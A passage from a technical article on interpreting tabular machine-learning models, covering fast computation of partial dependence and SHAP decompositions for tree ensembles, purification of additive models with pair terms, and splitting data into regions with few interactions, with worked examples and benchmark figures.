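| TreeSHAP, interventional | $D\,2^D\,n_e n_b$ | No |
| Zern and colleagues, 2023 | $2^D n_b + 3^D D\,n_e$ | No |
| FastPD | $2^{D+F}(n_e + n_b)$ | Yes |

The important difference is between $n_e n_b$ and $n_e + n_b$. Liu and colleagues timed the methods on 20 trees of depth 5 with seven features, using the same cases as background data and as cases to explain. When the number of cases rose from 1,000 to 8,000, direct averaging went from 217 seconds to almost four hours, and interventional TreeSHAP from 5 seconds to 295. FastPD and the method of Zern and colleagues each took less than 0.2 seconds for 1,000 cases and 1.26 seconds for 8,000. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds for 8,000 cases.

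FastPD uses a lot of memory on deep trees because the number of lists doubles with every new feature on a path. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping only the lengths of the lists after the first step and limiting the depth of the trees.

People who only want SHAP or interaction values have other fast options. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduces WOODELF. For each leaf, the algorithm records which splits on the path a case satisfies. Suppose a path has two splits on different features, and the case to be explained satisfies only the first while a background case satisfies only the second. A mixture of the two cases reaches the leaf only if it takes the first feature from the explained case and the second from the background case. All pairs with the same two patterns give the same condition, so the algorithm can handle them together. On two large industrial datasets, WOODELF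 was 16 to 31 times faster than the best earlier method on ordinary processors, and 24 to 333 times faster on graphics processors. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts it to deep trees, and *Woodelf++* (2026) extends the approach to partial dependence plots.

### Identical predictions, different explanations

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is fast because it explains a case without using background data. At a split on an unknown feature, it weights the two branches by how many training cases took each one, and the tree already stores these counts.

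The trouble is that they depend on the order of the splits. The small model above can be written as a tree that splits on feature 1 first or as one that splits on feature 2 first. The two trees have the same four leaves and make the same prediction for every case. For the case with both features low, Liu and colleagues get these values:

| | Correct | Feature 1 split first | Feature 2 split first |
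|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **SHAP value of feature 1** | **1.5** | **4.25** | **−1.25** |
| **SHAP value of feature 2** | **1.5** | **−1.25** | **4.25** |

Suppose the tree splits on feature 1 first and we know only that feature 1 is low. The method then follows the tree to a node with 750 cases, 500 of which have feature 2 low, so it weights the two leaves by 2/3 and 1/3, giving 10 · 2/3 − 5 · 1/3 = 5. This is conditional filling-in, because the weights are shares among the cases with feature 1 low. When only feature 2 is known, the weights at the first split come from all 2,500 cases, which is marginal filling-in. The method therefore mixes two value functions, and which one it applies to a feature depends on the shape of the tree.

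More data would not remove the error, because the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are the true proportions in this example. With unlimited data, the SHAP value of feature 1 would settle at 4.25, not 1.5. If the features were independent, the proportions would be the same at every node and the error would vanish as the data grew.

Liu and colleagues tested this in fitted models. They simulated 500 or 5,000 cases from the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.3 and added noise. They then trained boosted trees and estimated the SHAP values of feature 1, repeating each setting 100 times. FastPD's mean squared error fell substantially with more background cases, while that of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not fall. With eight features and correlations of 0.7, TreeSHAP did noticeably worse. Even with no correlation, FastPD was more accurate, because the path-dependent method has a smaller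 effective sample, using only the cases that reached a given node.

They also trained boosted trees on 96 public datasets and compared the average size of the most important components, taking FastPD with all the background data as the reference. Friedman's method, which uses the same path-dependent weights, was off by more than 30% in 33 datasets. FastPD was off by that much in 18 datasets with 50 background cases, and in 9 with 100. These counts don't separate large components from small ones, where a 30% relative error may not matter much. But the errors can change what a reader concludes. In a model predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, FastPD showed that being of prime working age interacts slightly positively with being a husband, and not at all or slightly negatively with being a wife. The path-dependent method showed no interaction for either.

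The figures for 50 and 100 cases also matter because, according to Liu and colleagues, the Python SHAP package uses at most 100 background cases for interventional TreeSHAP. If using all the data is too slow, they advise computing the components with 100 cases, repeating with 200, and checking that the results agree.

FastPD recovers the components of the fitted model, which can differ from those of the function that generated the data. At a correlation of 0.7, the fitted model's main effect differed visibly from that of the data-generating function. Liu and colleagues recommend using FastPD only for exploration when studying that function, and then applying statistical methods designed for the purpose.

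### The glex package

Most readers who want a full decomposition of a tree model will probably use *glex*, an R package by Wright, Meyer, Hiabu, Liu and colleagues. The current version (0.5.2, built in 2026) works with XGBoost, random forests from the ranger package, and random planted forests, a type of tree ensemble that Hiabu and Meyer helped design.

One function in the package computes the components, then uses them to compute the SHAP values and interaction values of every order. Other functions explain a single prediction, rank main effects and interactions by importance, and plot components involving up to three features. The package includes the bicycle rental data discussed earlier. Users install it from the developers' own repository. Its automatic checks currently pass on Linux and macOS but fail on Windows with both the release and development versions of R.

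Liu and colleagues added FastPD to the glex package. Earlier versions computed components with Friedman's path-dependent weights, so components published using those versions may contain the error described above. Anyone who reports results from glex should name the version.

### Removing a feature after training

With the components in hand, one can delete a feature from a trained model together with all its interactions. Let $V$ be the features to keep. Adding up only the components inside $V$ gives

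$$\tilde f(x_V) = \sum_{S \subseteq V} f_S(x_S) = v(V),$$

where the second equality is just the constraint that defines the decomposition. The new prediction is the old one averaged over the deleted feature. To delete sex from a salary model, for example, one predicts each person's salary as a man and as a woman and averages the two, weighted by the share of men and women in the data.

Deleting every component that contains a feature removes the feature from the model, but subtracting its SHAP value doesn't if the feature interacts with others. Take $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ with independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal probability. Deleting the components that contain feature 1 leaves $x_2$. Subtracting the SHAP value of feature 1 leaves $x_2 + x_1x_2$, which still depends on feature 1 because half of the interaction is in feature 2's SHAP value.

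Hiabu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earned one unit per weekly hour, and men got an extra 20 units. Men therefore earned about 30 units more on average, 10 from working longer hours and 20 from being male. Hiabu and colleagues compared the full model, a model retrained without the feature sex, and the full model with the components for sex deleted. They repeated the comparison on real income data, where the model predicts a probability.

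| Median gap between the sexes | Full model | Retrained without sex | Components deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Real income data | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Retraining the simulated model changed nothing, because hours and sex were so strongly correlated that the new model could use hours as a stand-in for sex. Deleting the components reduced the gap to almost exactly the part that hours explain. Subtracting the SHAP value of sex should have worked about as well here, because the simulated salaries had no interaction. It would not work as well if there were an interaction, for example if men also earned more per hour.

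The method assumes that the kept features don't influence the deleted one and that nothing unmeasured influences both. The deleted feature may influence the kept ones, and both may influence the outcome. Under these causal assumptions, the averaged prediction is what the model would predict if someone set the kept features by hand, which cuts their connection with the deleted feature. The assumptions seem reasonable for sex and working hours. They would fail if someone deleted neighbourhood and kept income, because income affects where people live. Hiabu and colleagues say they don't know the causal structure of the real income data, so the fall from 0.13 to 0.05 is harder to interpret.

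The assumption also doesn't establish whether the result is fair. In the simulation, the remaining gap of 10.57 counts as legitimate because it reflects working hours. But if women work shorter hours because employers refuse them full-time jobs, deleting sex from the model leaves that injustice in place.

### Methods for other decompositions and other models

FastPD works only with tree models. For other models, Liu and colleagues suggest training a tree model to imitate the original model's predictions and decomposing the imitation, which adds an approximation. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are more direct, but most compute a different decomposition from the one behind interventional SHAP. In that different decomposition, each component must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, the rule introduced above in connection with unused features.

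Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, computes that decomposition for trees. For each tree, the algorithm cuts the feature space into a grid at all the split points of each feature. Every component is constant within a grid cell. The algorithm then uses least squares to find the components that add up to the tree's output and average to zero over each cell of the coarser grids formed by fewer features. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of cases. If every tree is the sum of a function of one group of features and a function of another, any interaction across the groups is exactly zero. Bénard reports that TreeSHAP's components are close to these but noisier, and that their main effects can be entangled with interactions.

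For features with a limited number of categories, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* gives an explicit solution that needs only the model's predictions. It sets up one linear equation for each possible combination of feature values, so an exact solution is practical up to roughly 10,000 combinations. The computation took 0.5 seconds for a dataset on cars with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one on nursery school applications with 12,960. It only has to run once, and the explanation of any case is then immediately available.

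Larger problems have far more possible combinations of feature values than observed ones. For these, the algorithm adds functions one at a time, starting with main effects, until it can reproduce the model or reaches a limit. For example, the 22 features used by a model that recognises poisonous mushrooms have about $10^{14}$ possible combinations of values. The method took 0.3 seconds to find that this model consists almost entirely of main effects.

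When some combinations never occur, however, the decomposition is no longer unique. If two features are always equal, one can assign their whole effect to either. The algorithm assigns it to whichever it tries first, so the order of the columns can determine which feature gets a main effect. As the paper points out, any decomposition of such data has this ambiguity, but a reader who sees only the plots wouldn't know that the algorithm had made a choice.

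Ferrere and colleagues extend the approach to continuous features. Their estimator builds each component from polynomials divided by the estimated density of the features, and fits the coefficients to the model's predictions by least squares. They keep only main effects and, where necessary, pairwise interactions. On six datasets and up to four types of model, these components accounted for more than 80% of the variance of the predictions, and between 85% and 92% for boosted trees. The rest may be due to interactions among more features or to the crude estimator, and it isn't clear from these figures which. The calculation also grows quickly. With 81 features, pairs and polynomials up to degree five would require 81,406 coefficients.

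*STRIDE* (Ko, 2025) uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two cases are. For each group of features, the method adjusts the kernel so that it averages to zero over any feature in the group, then projects the model onto the result. This avoids going through every subset of features. On random forests for ten public datasets, the method's reconstruction of the model accounted for 81% to 99.9% of the variance in the predictions. *STRIDE* was typically three times faster than TreeSHAP, though slower on one small dataset. Ko also removed individual interactions from a model of Californian house prices. Removing the most important one reduced the share of variance that the model explained on new data by 2.3 percentage points, so the model was using that interaction to predict prices.

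The theory behind STRIDE assumes that features are independent, but longitude and latitude in California are not. Ko interprets their negative interaction as redundancy, meaning that they give overlapping information. König and colleagues' analysis of similar data suggests otherwise, and Oh's examples showed that the sign of an interaction alone can't establish redundancy.

Gaussian processes, which predict a probability distribution instead of a single number, can have the decomposition built in. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, study a type whose kernel is a sum over all groups of features. Each component then has its own formula, and the value function doesn't have to be estimated. Computing the SHAP values still means adding up exponentially many components, but algebraic identities shorten the calculation.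 For instance, to add up the products of all pairs in a list of numbers, one can subtract the sum of their squares from the square of their sum and halve the result, instead of multiplying each pair. With similar identities for larger groups, the computation time grows quadratically instead of exponentially with the number of features. The identities also give the uncertainty of each SHAP value.

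### How much of the list one can measure and read

Faster computation doesn't remove sampling error. A component of $k$ features adds and subtracts $2^k$ partial dependence values, all of them estimates except the one with all of the model's features known, which is the prediction itself. On the earlier checkerboard, where outputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, a partial dependence value estimated from 1,000 background cases has a standard error of about 0.016. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04 for a three-way component and about 0.18 for a seven-way component, compared with a true interaction of size 0.5.

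This fits Bordt and von Luxburg's earlier finding that one can measure a three-way checkerboard but only detect a seven-way one. They tested every order from two to ten, and the estimates gradually worsened as the order rose. In their nearest-neighbours classifier for travel data, many small high-order components were still imprecise with 5,000 background cases. Charts that sum the components of each order already looked stable, because errors in the individual components partly average out. An analyst can therefore trust a statement like "this model has a lot of four-way interactions" before trusting the plot of any particular interaction.

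How much this matters depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measure the average degree of interaction by weighting the order of each component by its size:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_S |S|\cdot|f_S(X_S)|\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_S |f_S(X_S)|\big]}$$

In the ±1 version of $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, each main effect has size 1 and the interaction has size 2, so the degree is (1 + 1 + 2 · 2)/4 = 1.5. A model with no interactions and an average output of zero has a degree of 1.

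They computed the degree of interaction for a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbours classifier on four datasets. It varied widely between models and datasets. Nearest neighbours had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM, so having many interactions doesn't indicate a good model. Many interactions also don't always make a model hard to explain. One can explain a nearest-neighbours prediction by showing the similar cases it came from, which is much simpler than listing its components. The random forest they plotted for income data also relied heavily on high-order interactions. For such models, a complete decomposition takes a lot of computation, and the result is imprecise and long.

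A complete decomposition can be too long to understand, even when its components are exact. Mohammadi and colleagues have a formula for each component, but they think people can't take in so many, and compare doing so to reading a random forest tree by tree. So they add the components back up into SHAP values, which shortens the explanation but merges main effects and interactions.

As a compromise, Liu and colleagues propose keeping only the main effects and pair interactions, and reporting the average difference between this shortened model and the original. With twenty features, that still leaves 20 curves and 190 pair plots, but one can sort these by size and show only the largest. The reported difference is essential because nobody can tell from the plots alone how much is missing. In the categorical experiments, main effects reproduced the mushroom model almost perfectly and explained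 45% of the variance for a model of the board game Connect Four. They explained only 0.3% for a model that recognises poker hands, since a single card gives almost no information about whether a hand contains a pair or a straight.

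## Using models or regions with few interactions

If a model has no interactions, its SHAP values contain only main effects. An analyst who can still choose the model can therefore train one with few interactions. For an existing model, the analyst can look for regions of the data where the model has few interactions and explain each region separately.

### SHAP values of an additive model

A purely additive model, meaning a GAM without interaction terms, has the form

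$$f(x) = c + \sum_k g_k(x_k)$$

With marginal filling-in, revealing feature $k$ replaces the average height of its curve with the height at the feature's actual value. The other terms stay as they were, so the change is the same in every order, and the SHAP value is

$$\phi_k = g_k(x_k) - \mathbb{E}[g_k(X_k)].$$

Suppose an additive model of flat prices adds €60,000 for a size of 50 m², and its size term averages €75,000 over the background data. Every 50 m² flat then has a SHAP value of −€15,000 for size, whatever its other features. The curve of the size term, shifted down by €75,000 so that it averages zero, shows the SHAP value for every size. Additive classifiers usually add up their terms in log odds, so their curves show SHAP values for log odds, not for probabilities.

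Many GAMs also include some pair terms. A popular example is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves and pair terms from small trees. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each pair interaction that involves it, so SHAP again merges the two kinds of effect. But the model is small enough to show in full. One with ten features and five pairs needs only ten curves and five heat maps. Interaction values of order two also recover its effects exactly, by the theorem for low-order models. Reading the effects directly from the fitted terms is riskier, because a pair term can contain main effects.

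### Moving a main effect out of a pair term

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the AND model from earlier, with each feature coded as 0 or 1. If the four combinations are equally common, the output averages 0 when feature 1 is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1, so feature 1 has a main effect. Yet one can write the model as a single pair term with both curves at zero, which makes it look like a pure interaction.

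Their algorithm, called purification, treats the pair term as a table with a row for each value of feature 1 and a column for each value of feature 2. It subtracts each row's average from the row and adds that average to feature 1's curve, then does the same with each column's average and feature 2's curve. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. None of these steps changes the prediction.

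| Term | At the start | Row averages moved | Column averages moved | Curve averages moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Feature 1 at 0, at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| Feature 2 at 0, at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| Pair at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pair at (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pair at (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
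| Pair at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the case (1, 1), each SHAP value is 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375. Halving the original pair term would give 0.5. After purification, logical OR has the same main effects and an interaction of the same size but opposite sign.

When some combinations are more common than others, the algorithm weights the averages accordingly. Removing the column averages can then bring back small row averages, so the algorithm repeats the steps until none remain. In simulations, the first pass moved almost everything. With correlated features, the result differs from the decomposition behind interventional SHAP because the weights come from the joint distribution. Applying the earlier inclusion and exclusion formula to the fitted pair term gives that decomposition without repeated steps.

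How much purification changes a model's terms depends on how the model was trained. Lengerich and colleagues compared boosted trees of depth two, which don't prioritise main effects, with an additive model that fits its curves first and its pair terms afterwards. Before purification, the latitude and longitude term in the boosted model of Californian house prices put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact. In the additive model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function. Fitting the curves first therefore helps but doesn't replace purification.

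Purification also affects conclusions about what models can learn. An earlier study tested whether random forests find interactions between genetic variants, using data simulated from several formulas. The formula labelled "interaction only" had no main effects as written, but Lengerich and colleagues found main effects of 0.5 after purifying it. The one labelled "synergistic" had main effects of 1.5 after purification, and the interactions were equally strong in both. The forests therefore did better on some formulas than others because of differences in the main effects, which the original formulas had obscured.

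### Additive models that return SHAP values

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, avoid the separate purification step by changing the training. Their method repeatedly picks a training case and a random set $S$ of known features. It then adds up only the components whose features all belong to $S$, and adjusts them so that the sum approaches the expected output. With outputs centred at zero, it minimises

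$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\Big| v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} f_T(x_T) \Big|^2,$$

where $k$ is the highest order allowed and the random sets have the same weights as in the regression that defines SHAP values. A component has to be useful even when the others are missing, so a main effect can't hide in a pair term. Afterwards the model returns SHAP values along with its prediction. In simulations with ten features, it learned them more accurately than FastSHAP, an earlier network trained to output SHAP values without the additive structure.

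These are conditional SHAP values. A purely additive version can't reproduce SHAP values that differ between cases with the same feature value, because each of its numbers depends on only one feature.

Enouen and Liu turn this limit into a test. If a purely additive model can match the accuracy or the predictions of a black box, they regard SHAP as generally trustworthy on that dataset, and otherwise they advise caution. They tried it on three kinds of data:

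| Data and measure | Purely additive | With low-order interactions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, error (lower is better) | 17.4% | 6.23% | 6.59% |
| Tree species on a plot of land, accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |

(They label the bicycle figures $R^2$ but describe them as normalised squared errors, which is the only reading that fits the text.) For bicycles, a purely additive model mainly misses the interaction between hour and working day. It has to use the same daily curve for working and non-working days, so it predicts too many commuters on Sunday mornings. For birds, the additive model scores each patch of the photograph separately. Even blocks of nine patches recovered less than half of the gap.

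The test is useful as a warning, but passing it proves less than Enouen and Liu suggest. The model $x_1 + x_2$ would pass, despite its conditional interaction when the features are correlated. In their own theorems, additive models are a larger class than models without conditional interactions. Marginal SHAP values have a different problem, because the two models may agree on real cases but differ on the artificial ones that marginal filling-in creates. Comparing their predictions on those artificial cases too would reveal such differences. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the additive model may be badly trained.

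### What the restriction costs in accuracy

On ordinary tabular data, excluding high-order interactions usually reduces predictive performance only slightly. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. The additive models did particularly well on smaller datasets.

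Boosted trees are a harder test. Ferrere and colleagues trained several kinds of model on six datasets, with these scores for predictive performance (1 is perfect):

| Data | Boosted trees | Neural network | Additive with pairs (EBM) | Purely additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | – |
| Californian housing | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Census income | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
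| Electrical grid | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Superconductors | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |

The EBM scores best on the diabetes data and is within 0.04 of the best model on the other two datasets. A purely additive model, which also leaves out pairwise interactions, falls much further behind on two of the three datasets. On the electrical grid data, the neural network falls 0.02 short of a perfect score, the EBM 0.06 and the purely additive model 0.12.

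Additive models with pairs were also competitive in larger comparisons from 2026. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), an EBM with default settings scores 1,191.5, just above the boosted-tree package LightGBM with default settings (1,183.8) and also above tuned random forests. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves. It ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, against 29 other methods for regression and 32 for classification. They also report that the additive structure helped when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

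But boosted trees are no longer the strongest competitor. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training, are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate. An additive model that matches boosted trees may therefore still be a few points less accurate than the best available model. Whether that matters depends on the use, and an average can hide large errors in one group, such as the Sunday cyclists.

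### Splitting the data where effects differ

Someone explaining an existing model can't remove its interactions, but can divide the data into regions where few remain. Herbinger and colleagues do this with an algorithm called GADGET. It can use SHAP values, but the version based on individual conditional expectation curves, one for each case, is easiest to follow.

GADGET first shifts each curve so that it averages zero, which removes everything that doesn't depend on the plotted feature. If the feature has no interactions, the curves of all cases now coincide. For feature $j$ and a region $A$, the algorithm measures how far they are from coinciding:

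$$R_j(A) = \sum_{x_j}\ \sum_{i \in A} \Big( h_j\big(x_j, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big) - \bar h_j(x_j) \Big)^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the shifted curve of case $i$ and $\bar h_j$ is the average curve in the region. The main effect is the same in every curve, so it cancels in the subtraction and $R_j$ measures only interactions. GADGET tries every split feature and threshold, adds up $R_j$ over both resulting parts and all features of interest, and keeps the split with the smallest total. It then repeats this within each part.

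The earlier simulation with crossing lines shows how the search works. The outcome is $3x_1 + x_3$ if feature 3 is positive and $-3x_1 + x_3$ otherwise, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curves for feature 1 have slopes of 3 and −3, and their average is flat. The mean squared distance of the curves from this average is 3. Splitting on feature 3 at 0.5 reduces it to 2, because the upper part contains only slopes of 3 but the lower part still contains both slopes. A split at 0.2 reduces it to 1, and a split at 0 reduces it to 0. For a neural network fitted to 500 noisy cases, GADGET split at −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the variation for feature 1 and 99% over all features.

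After a split, one has to recompute the SHAP values with background data from the region only. For the case $x_1 = x_3 = 0.5$ in the true function, this gives:

| | Background: all data | Background: feature 3 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of feature 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of feature 3 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Prediction | 2 | 2 |

In the region, feature 1 gets its full effect of 3 × 0.5 instead of half. Feature 3 gets zero, even though it determines the sign of that effect. Its influence is now in the region's definition and average, so the zero would be misleading if the explanation omitted them.

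Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to three real datasets. For bicycle rentals, a single split into working days and days off removed 88% of the variation due to interactions in the two features they analysed. For a model of violent reoffending, splits at an age of about 32 and at four previous crimes gave four regions and removed 86%. The smallest region had only 283 of the 3,373 defendants, so its averages use much less background data. For a spam filter with 57 features, they first selected the 12 features whose curves varied more than in models retrained on shuffled labels. Splitting the data into five regions then removed 67%.

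### Splitting until explanations agree

A similar method starts from the observation that explanation methods often give different results for the same model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, show that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance differ only in how they count interactions. Partial dependence omits them, SHAP splits each one equally among the features involved, and their version of permutation importance gives each of those features the full interaction. Without interactions, all three give a feature its main effect.

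They grow a tree whose leaves are the regions, using one of several criteria. One is the mean squared error from replacing the model with its constant and main effects, recomputed for each region:

$$L(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\Big(f(x^{(i)}) - f_\emptyset - \sum_k f_k(x^{(i)}_k)\Big)^2$$

Another criterion is the squared gap between the partial dependence and permutation values. For a single prediction, these are the feature's standalone and in-context effects, respectively. Laberge and colleagues prove that GADGET's criterion for shifted curves belongs to the same family, so it should also bring the methods closer together.

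Predictions usually vary less within a smaller region, which automatically makes all the explanations smaller and reduces their differences. To check whether this was the whole effect, Laberge and colleagues compared their trees with random ones and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. They used 60 models, consisting of random forests and boosted trees, across six datasets. The ordinary trees made the explanations smallest, but the new criteria reduced the disagreement more. Where the criteria differed significantly, the one measuring the gap between standalone and in-context effects worked best.

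Some regions also made sense to people who knew the subject. For random forests predicting income, the first split always separated married from unmarried people. In a model of loads on a helicopter part, altitude mattered more when the pilot's control was tilted forward, which suggests high speed. Engineers at the manufacturer confirmed this interpretation.

### Where regions stop helping

Using a few regions works well when one feature acts like a switch, but less well when an effect changes gradually. Take the model $x_1x_2$ with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Splitting feature 1 at zero leaves an interaction of $(x_1 - 0.5)x_2$ in the upper half, with a quarter of the original variance. Four equal regions leave a sixteenth of the variance and eight leave a sixty-fourth, so the interaction shrinks but never disappears. In Herbinger and colleagues' experiments with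 a similar gradual interaction, the typical number of regions was between 3 and 7.5, depending on the version of the method, and 6–20% of the variation remained.

Interactions among many features are even harder to handle. Suppose a model computes $x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1. Splitting on feature 1 leaves $x_2x_3$ or $-x_2x_3$, so the error of the main effects is as large as before. A second split would remove the error, but a search that evaluates one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first. For a simulated robot arm with many interacting joints, Laberge and colleagues found that even eight regions were not enough.

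The regions also depend on how one measures the effects. In the switch example, with a correlation of 0.9 between features 1 and 3 and a neural network as the model, the version of GADGET based on individual curves made its first split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs. The version based on SHAP values did so in 3%, and the version based on local slopes, which avoids unrealistic combinations of values, never did. However, a feature's SHAP value includes only a share of each interaction, which can keep GADGET from finding further splits. In a test with interactions of up to four features, it made a second level of splits in about 90% of runs when it recomputed the SHAP values after the first level, but in only 10% when it didn't.

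It is therefore useful to check whether different splitting rules agree. Both methods first split the bicycle data by working day. Herbinger and colleagues then split working days by temperature when they allowed it, while one of Laberge and colleagues' trees split both working and non-working days by hour. The first split is probably a property of the model, but the later ones may depend on the rule or the sample of cases. Using more regions also means more plots to read, and it adds jumps at the borders between regions that the model doesn't have.

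### Choosing between the two

For a new model of tabular data, I would first train an additive model with pair terms and compare its errors with those of the best unrestricted model, both overall and in the groups that matter. If the difference is small, the model with pair terms is the better choice, because its purified curves and heat maps show everything it does. The case for it is strongest on small datasets. A purely additive model is simpler still, and its SHAP values need no decomposition, but it can lose a lot of accuracy, as it does on the housing and electrical grid data.

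Splitting the data into regions is the better option if a model with few interactions loses too much accuracy or the current model is already in use, provided that the effects of the other features depend mainly on one or two features. Working days and marital status are good features to split on because readers already think in those categories. The explanation should give each region's definition, its average prediction and how much interaction remains within it. If much interaction remains after splitting into three or four regions, it is better to keep the data together and plot the largest components, or to report interaction values for individual predictions.

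Neither option is promising for photographs. The additive bird model was about half as accurate as the neural network, and a threshold on one pixel's brightness doesn't define a region that anyone could interpret.
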